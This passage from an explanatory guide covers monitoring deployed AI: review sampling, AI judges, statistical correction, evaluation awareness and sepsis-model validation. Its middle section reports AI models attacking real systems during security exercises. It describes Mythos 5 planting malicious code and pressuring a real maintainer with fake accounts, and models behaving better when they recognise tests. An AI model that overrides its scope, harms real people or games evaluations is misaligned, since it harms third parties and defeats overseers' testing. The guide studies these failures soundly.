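Risk-based sampling selects more cases from groups where errors are likely or expensive. Suppose 2,000 of the week's 20,000 decisions concern orders above $300, and the assistant gets 10 per cent of these wrong and 4 per cent of the rest, or 4.6 per cent overall. If reviewers check 300 expensive orders and 100 others, they will find about 34 errors, compared with about 18 in a random sample of 400. The raw error rate in this sample is 8.5 per cent, well above the overall rate. The retailer can correct it by weighting each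 group by its share of all decisions (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6). However, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the random sample, because only 100 orders now represent 90 per cent of decisions. If reviewers simply pick whatever looks suspicious, the retailer can't correct the rate because it doesn't know the weights.

Complaints take little effort to collect and sometimes reveal a failure that nobody had thought to look for, but they are almost useless for measuring how often failures happen. Customers who wrongly receive $900 rarely report it, and a participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys or that only unhappy people would answer them. The number of complaints can also double because the retailer made the complaint form easier to find.

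It makes sense to reserve part of the reviewers' time for a random sample every month, whatever else is going on, and to report risk-based and complaint-based findings separately.

### AI judges

An AI judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs, can read every decision that system makes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well AI judges work in medicine, where one company's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week.

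Automated judges often spot errors in what a text says but miss omissions. Judges of eight different designs detected added or altered facts in clinical notes well, but they told an intact note from one with a fact removed little better than chance. Asking them to check completeness did not solve this. Having them check each fact in the transcript against the note, one at a time, partly did.

The wording of a judge's instruction can greatly affect its verdicts. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. In a paediatric evaluation, judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale, but when told to give a pass or fail, they passed 89 to 100 per cent of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

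A single agreement figure can hide the failures a judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe, in which two judges each agree with clinicians on 95. One judge misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but raises five false alarms. Anyone choosing between them needs to know each judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it detects.

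Expert judgment is also an imperfect standard. Three urologists who applied the same guidelines to the same consultations reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want several clinicians to rate the same cases independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, before anyone measures the judge's performance. Of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, 13 had no expert validation.

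Judges are also biased in other ways, such as towards longer answers and outputs from their own model family. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that swapping the order of paired answers changed 32 per cent of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12 to 15 per cent of those from judges in the stronger MiniMax family. The test set was deliberately difficult, and newer models may do better, but anyone who uses a judge to compare two versions of a system should still randomise the order of the answers.

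Adding judges helps less than it seems to because their errors are often correlated. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly and took a majority vote, the errors were strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.97, where 1 means all votes are wrong together). Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. In the paediatric evaluation, mixed panels agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge.

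Abou Mrad and colleagues' central argument is that a judge that helped to choose a change should not supply the only evidence that the change worked. If the retailer tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one that its judge scores highest, it selects for whatever the judge fails to detect, and the score can rise while decisions get worse. In one clinical study, new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points as measured by one judge and 13.1 as measured by another, but they also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. The argument is surely right, and it applies to refunds as much as to medicine. The paper also proposes more detailed reporting requirements, which Abou Mrad and colleagues say still need testing.

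### Did the system change, or the judge?

Suppose the judge used to flag 5 per cent of refund decisions and now flags 8 per cent. The assistant may have become worse, or the company behind the judge may have updated its model without telling anyone.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) checks whether a shift in scores comes from the judge by having the current judge regularly rescore some cases from a fixed set of old ones that people have already labelled. The cases and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in these scores must come from the judge. Li tested the method on two real changes. It attributed the shift to the judge in 60 of 60 runs when a different version of the model replaced the judge, and in 110 of 120 runs when the judge received stricter instructions.

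If both alarms go off close together, Li's rule always blames the judge, so a real decline in the system can go unnoticed for a while. Fixed cases also grow old. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that they cannot show whether the judge still works on the current mix of cases, and would add human review of new ones. Taken together, the three measurements separate the likeliest explanations:

| Judge's flags on live decisions | Judge's flags on fixed cases | Errors people find in a new random sample | Likely explanation |
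|---|---|---|---|
| More | Same | More | The assistant is worse, or requests are harder |
| More | More | Same | The judge has become stricter |
| Same | Same | More | The assistant makes errors that the judge misses |

### Combining the judge with human labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that using the judge alone gives a biased result and using only a small human-labelled sample gives a noisy one. The retailer can combine the two with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over all cases and corrects it by the judge's average error on the cases that people have checked.

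In one week the judge scores all 20,000 decisions and flags 6.6 per cent as wrong. Reviewers check a random 400 of them. The judge flagged 24 of these (6.0 per cent) and the reviewers find 18 wrong (4.5 per cent), so the judge's rate is 1.5 points too high on this sample. The estimate is

6.6 + (4.5 − 6.0) = 5.1 per cent.

The same sum can be written as 4.5 + (6.6 − 6.0). The judge's flags suggest that the 400 decisions were slightly easier than the week as a whole, so the human figure goes up by 0.6 points.

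The estimate is unbiased, however poor the judge is, because the 400 were chosen at random. On average, the judge flags the same share of the 400 as of all 20,000, so the two shares cancel out and leave the true error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for systems monitored over time and uses it to build alarms.

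The precision depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree. They disagree on 8 of the 400 decisions, 7 flagged only by the judge and 1 only by the reviewers. If "wrong" counts as 1 and "right" as 0, subtracting the judge's verdict from the reviewers' gives −1 seven times, +1 once and 0 for the other 392. The average is −0.015, and the variance is 8/400 − 0.015² ≈ 0.0198. The standard error is √(0.0198/400) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. The judge's 6.6 per cent adds no sampling error because it covers every decision that week.

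With human labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.045 × 0.955/400) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 points, and reviewers would have to check about 870 decisions to reduce it to 0.7 points.

One week is still too little to support the claim that no more than 6 per cent of decisions are wrong, since the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. Over a month with 1,000 checks and the same rate of disagreement, an estimate of 5.1 per cent would support the claim, with a one-sided upper limit of about 5.8 per cent. Human labels alone would be inconclusive at that rate, because 51 errors in 1,000 checks is more than the 47 allowed. However, the retailer has to write the method into the claim beforehand, rather than bring in the judge only after an inconclusive month.

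### When the gain disappears

The judge no longer improves the estimate once it disagrees with the reviewers about as often as the reviewers find errors. Suppose the judge still flags 24 of the 400 decisions, but only 12 of them are among the 18 real errors. The judge and the reviewers then disagree on 18 decisions, and the standard error is about 1.06 points, slightly larger than without the judge.

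Weighting the judge's contribution by w prevents this loss. The estimate becomes 4.5 + w × (6.6 − 6.0), where w = 1 gives the estimate above and w = 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight in the original example is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 4.9 per cent with a standard error of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues keep the estimate unbiased by choosing the weight from earlier data only.

With the best weight, and far more judged cases than checked ones, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times that from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers'. Here ρ² is about 0.65. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a ρ² of at least 0.4 as a rule of thumb for when a judge is worth having. At 0.4, 400 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as 667 human labels alone, but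 at 0.1 they are equivalent to only 444, which hardly justifies the effort of adding a judge.

Another approach estimates how often the judge misses real errors and how often it flags correct decisions, then uses both rates to estimate the system's true error rate. In the example, the judge catches 17 of 18 real errors and wrongly flags 7 of 382 correct decisions, which again gives an estimate of 5.1 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this kind of correction, too, beats human labels only for some combinations of judge quality and true error rate.

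Neither correction works if the labelled cases are a biased sample. If the 400 labelled cases came from complaints, the retailer would be applying the judge's error on complaints to all the other cases.

The correction can miss errors that are rare but serious. Suppose that in 10 of the week's 20,000 decisions the assistant ignored a report of an injury, and that the judge missed all ten. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of them is among the 400. The correction would then not reflect these errors, and the small standard error would not reveal them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts judges as replacements for people in some low-stakes settings but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment. To find injury reports, the retailer's reviewers will have to keep searching the requests themselves.

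## Testing a live system that may recognise the test

Reviewers who search every request can find only failures that have already happened. To learn what its assistant would do if a customer wrote that a battery was burning in the kitchen, the retailer can stage the situation rather than wait for a real fire. Staged tests suit events that are rare or too dangerous to allow in real use. They also make two versions of a system easier to compare, because both can receive the same cases.

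Finding rare failures through observation alone can take an enormous amount of data. After some of its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts and found four such incidents in all. Anthropic had not anticipated them in its pre-release tests because nobody had staged an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

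Every staged test relies on the assumption that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. A language model, unlike a car's brakes, may behave differently when it is being watched.

### Mentioning a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Evaluators usually measure it by reading the reasoning the model writes out as it works (its chain of thought) and counting the runs in which it mentions a test. They can also ask the model afterwards what the exercise was for.

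These methods can give very different figures. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied eight models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in 2 per cent of runs, but when asked, it named that purpose in 45 per cent of its answers. The 2 per cent figure may be too low, because models do not write down everything that influences them, and the 45 per cent figure may be too high, because the question itself can make a model suspicious.

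Models also sometimes misclassify real use as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model mistook real internal work for a simulation 0.76 per cent of the time.

A model can mention a test without behaving any differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) told OpenAI's agents that they were being evaluated and found no significant change in their performance on safety tests. Telling the agents what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives shifted performance in opposite directions.

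*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that appears to contradict this result. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. But the line also gave a clue to what the test measured, so the two results may be compatible. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

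Researchers can also reduce a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. According to Longterm Wiki, suppressing an internal signal associated with testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, cut the rate at which it mentioned tests from about 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. This suggests that awareness of the test had improved the model's results, although altering its internal activity may have other effects.

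### When awareness rises and bad behaviour falls

Let a be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, m its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and u its rate in the others. The test then shows a rate of

a × m + (1 − a) × u.

In real use, where a model should seldom think it is in a test, the rate will be close to u.

Suppose an old version of a system never recognises the test and misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs. A new version recognises the test in 90 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs overall. It may have improved tenfold, misbehaving in 1 per cent of runs whether or not it recognises the test. Or it may never misbehave when it recognises the test and still misbehave 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't, in which case the overall rate is also 1 per cent (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) but users would see no improvement.

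The evaluator could look only at the runs in which the model did not mention recognising the test. That would leave 50 of the 500 runs, with about five cases of misbehaviour if nothing had improved and probably none or one if the improvement were real. However, the model may have recognised some of these tests without mentioning it. The scenarios it failed to recognise may also be the milder ones, in which any model would behave well. It is safer to change the model's awareness and keep the scenario the same, as peralice did.

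On peralice's set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Outside those recognisable tests, however, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The internet connection was real, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had called the people it targeted "personas" in its reasoning, so the obvious explanation was that it took them for part of the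 simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the case. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and inserted as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16.

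When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run observed, even with all 16 clarifications. Preparing an attack counted as continuing. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

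If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The replays are therefore strong evidence against this innocent explanation, but they do not rule it out, because the clarifications appeared in a summary that also described a half-finished plan, and the model may have suspected, correctly this time, that the replay was a simulation. Mythos 5 appears to have responded much more to the order not to attack than to the clarifications about who would be hurt.

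In Mythos 5's answers to questions, Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model sometimes cited the year 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although it was released in June 2026. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task, but they admit that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

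Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Why the newer models' results are hard to interpret

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 similar, fully simulated scenarios and ran each model between 200 and 500 times. Opus and Mythos are Anthropic's models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

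| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going ahead | Runs in which it stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
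| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 had far better results, but Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently credit this to better alignment because these models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. GPT-5.5's result of zero is also weak evidence of good alignment, because that model mostly stopped when it met practical obstacles and might go further where an attack was easier.

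GPT-6 Astra's result may be biased in the opposite direction. A model may take risks it would avoid in reality if it infers that its surroundings are fake, which makes the test overstate the danger. If it instead infers that someone is testing its alignment, it may behave unusually well, and the test then understates the danger. A single figure for "awareness" would combine these two effects.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output includes a claim that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5's output included the same claim while it was attacking real people. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model identifies the situation as a possible test.

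Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. The company reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the newer models' better behaviour.

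The best evidence for training comes from Anthropic's September assessment of its own, separate incidents. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that the company had kept out of training. However, a model might also recognise that evaluation as a test.

The same assessment gives a reason to be cautious about absolute rates. In Anthropic's simulated replication of one of those incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1 per cent or less. The tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so the figures need not conflict, but neither set predicts a rate in ordinary use. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the rates.

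### Tests built from real traffic

An evaluator can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real use. OpenAI ran such "production evaluations" in December 2025. Longterm Wiki reports that models showed much less awareness of being tested in them than in tests before release. OpenAI's later method, deployment simulation, takes the opening of a past conversation, lets a new model write the next reply, and scores that reply for unwanted behaviour. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that these simulations came much closer than traditional tests to the level of awareness found in real traffic.

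In a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of misbehaviour would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The retailer could do the same by giving a new version of its assistant last month's requests, with payments disconnected. But a random sample of those requests would again contain very few reports of injuries or dangerous products. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, saying that the simulations represent only risks that exceed a certain frequency in current traffic. The retailer therefore also needs targeted tests, which can examine behaviour that almost never occurs in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and audits by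 people trying to make the model misbehave.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions have consequences. If an agent looks up an order, the simulator must supply a plausible record, and if the agent then changes that record, the next lookup must show the change. An inconsistency may reveal the simulation. Outsiders lack access to real conversations, which are private, but in the paper, simulations based on public chat collections also gave informative predictions.

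### Replaying recorded cases

A replay starts from a real situation and lets the evaluator change one fact at a time, which makes it better than a new scenario for finding out why a system failed. It needs the detailed logs described earlier, as well as invented responses once the system departs from the recording. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it too often suspected that it was in a simulation.

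A single recorded run may also not show how a model usually behaves. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the case from points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original run alone would have made it seem more cautious than it was.

Investigators can also use replays to correct their initial conclusions. In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. After its replays, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said.

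### Comparing predicted rates with observed ones

The most direct way to check a test is to record the rate it predicts and then measure the rate in use. Suppose tests predict that the assistant will promise customers something outside the refund policy in 2 per cent of cases. In a random sample of 1,000 cases, reviewers should find about 20 such promises, and usually between 12 and 28 allowing for chance. If they find 45, the test underestimated the rate, whether because the model recognised the test or because the test cases were too easy.

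Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in production, and all six did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. OpenAI is starting to track this gap. Such a comparison is fair only if reviewers are equally likely to notice a failure in both settings, because undetected failures in production make the system look safer there than in the test.

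This check works best for failures that are common and do little harm. If a failure could kill someone, the retailer can't wait for enough cases to find out whether its prediction was right. It could check predictions about milder failures, such as slow alerts, but getting those right would not prove that the test also predicts fatal ones.

### Leaked test questions

Test-set leakage occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model may then score well by recall and may also recognise the test more easily. Publishing evidence can increase the risk of leakage. Anthropic released the full transcript of its Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, but a future model may train on that transcript, which would weaken any test closely based on it.

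NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST published in January 2026 to announce the draft, notes that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. The retailer has an advantage over benchmark publishers because it can write new cases each quarter from recent requests and keep them private. It should also keep some old cases for comparison. If the assistant does much better on those than on equally difficult new ones, leakage is a likely reason.

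## Checking that the system still does its job

Results on staged cases, even new and private ones, only predict how a system will perform in real use. To find out whether a system is still valid, its operator has to compare its outputs with what happened to the people concerned, in the place where staff use it, which is called local validation. Hospitals have more experience of this than most organisations, partly because they often learn within days whether a patient became ill. Their best-documented case is a program that warns staff of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that affects about one in three patients who die in US hospitals.

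### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a system's ability to give higher scores to people who will become ill than to people who will not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who became ill had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

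Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a system gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent risk, about 20 of them should become ill. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a doctor who treats anyone above 15 per cent would fail to treat patients whose true risk is between 15 and 30 per cent. Conversely, a system that gives every patient the hospital's average risk is well calibrated overall but useless for deciding whom to treat.

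To validate the system locally, a hospital defines the illness, chooses a period, leaves out predictions that came too late to help, and calculates both measures for its own patients. It should then repeat the calculation for each site and patient group, because an average can hide a decline at one site or in one group, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They recommend that hospitals test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. They also cite a review that found plans for surveillance after release in only 9 per cent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

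### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient from their record. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7 per cent), and the model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but caught only 843 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. About 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. All but 183 of the 843 patients it caught had received antibiotics in time.

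Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUROCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but it measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Hospitals buy early-warning systems to learn of sepsis before then.

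A later study of 77,000 adults, which the University of Michigan described in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), shows how much the model's measured accuracy depends on when its scores are taken. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87 per cent of the time. This fell to 62 per cent when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model's scores had apparently reflected suspicions that doctors had already shown in their orders.

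Epic disputed the 2021 results, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration, without the tuning a hospital should do first, and a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team willing to check many patients. However, Michigan's hospital had adopted that threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have raised the sensitivity above 33 per cent. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds.

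Epic made a better point when it said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit if staff can act on the alerts, but there were about 38 stays with an alert for each such patient. Whether the benefit justifies that many checks depends on how long a check takes and what the nurses would otherwise be doing.

Other hospitals got similar results from this version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

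### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version kept most of its advantage, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The new version is clearly better, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

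Most alerts are still false. At a threshold that catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The 60 per cent also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

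The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the unadjusted second version ran without showing its scores to staff. For each stay, they first used only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, if the patient never had sepsis, in the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

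The first method overstates the model's performance because it selects scores by the time at which sepsis began, which staff don't yet know when they are treating the patient. It still makes some sense for a team that keeps a list of patients to watch, but a nurse who has to respond to each alert needs the second figure. Many hospitals also mute alerts for some hours after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues found values of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over four hours in the hospitals that had adjusted the model. Adjustment may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also calculated their figures differently.

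### When fewer patients are ill

Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it stays silent for 90 per cent of the patients who are not ill. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so 80 of 170 alerts (47 per cent) are right. If only 20 of 1,000 are ill, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 98, so 14 per cent are right. In general, with prevalence p (the share of patients who are ill), the share of correct alerts is

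sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The system distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones as well as it did before. But most of its alerts will be false, and staff may start to ignore them. The predicted risks will also be too high on average, so the hospital may need to recalibrate the system. An operator who sees the share of correct alerts fall should check whether the prevalence has changed before concluding that the system has become worse.

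The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to the next, which they often do not. Tuttle and colleagues applied a single threshold to patients of all ages:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
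| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest. Only 14 per cent of alerts for the oldest patients were right, because the model also flagged nearly a third of those without sepsis. If the groups had differed only in how common sepsis was, about 77 per cent would have been right. The overall AUROC of 0.86 does not show this shortfall. Results for small groups need some caution. Only 54 of the youngest patients' stays involved sepsis, so the sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 49 per cent.

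### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital's system flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 200, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 100. The records now show 40 deteriorations among 200 alerts, so the alerts appear to have been right 20 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 50 per cent. A more effective treatment would make the system look even less accurate. If the hospital retrains the system on these records, the new version may rate such patients as fairly low-risk and stop flagging them.

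Alerts can also make a system look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and a doctor may do both because of an alert. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, and that the problem has "no standard solution". They are somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed level after the second version arrived. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the first version, so level rates show only that the new alerts distorted the records no more than the old ones did.

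The cleanest remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital withholds 20 of the 200, about 10 of those patients will deteriorate, which lets it estimate the true figure of 50 per cent. Comparing them with the treated patients also shows how much the alerts help. However, treatment would have prevented six of those ten deteriorations. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only 20 patients the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 27 to 73 per cent. Narrowing it to 10 points on either side would mean withholding nearly 100 alerts, which would lead to about 30 avoidable deteriorations.

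No ethics committee should accept withholding the alerts if the hospital already knows that they save people. If nobody knows whether they help, withholding them is an ordinary clinical trial, and the alerts may be giving flagged patients unnecessary antibiotics and no benefit. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the second version reduces deaths. Randomising is easiest at launch, when a hospital can introduce the system ward by ward in random order. The hospital can also run the system silently first, as the Boston hospitals did, but a silent run delays any benefit and its result describes only the period before launch. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

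Causal adjustment instead uses existing records to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones and estimate what would have happened without treatment. It doesn't require withholding care from anyone, but the estimate can easily be wrong. Suppose nurses leave 40 flagged patients untreated and 4 of them deteriorate. If the nurses held back because those 40 looked well, 10 per cent is a poor estimate of how many of the other patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and the records may not contain what the nurses saw. If staff treat every flagged patient, there is no untreated group for comparison.

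The third option is to monitor a quantity that treatment does not alter. Clinicians can read the record as it stood at the time of the alert, without knowing what followed, and judge whether the patient needed attention. The hospital can also count patients who deteriorated without an alert, since no alert affected their care. Both methods take staff time but put nobody at risk. The first relies on clinicians' opinions instead of patient outcomes, and the second detects only the cases the system missed. Alerts should not be counted as correct whenever the patient deteriorated or received treatment, because all 200 alerts in the example would then count as correct.

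For an established system whose alerts lead to effective treatment, reviewing records and counting misses is probably the best a hospital can do. Randomisation is easier to justify for new systems and major new versions.

### Whether people decide better

Accurate predictions are of little use if the people who receive them decide no better than before. For example, if the retailer's staff approve the refunds that its assistant proposes, the retailer should score the decisions that the staff and the assistant reach together. A study from Oxford shows that a model's results can differ greatly from its users' results.

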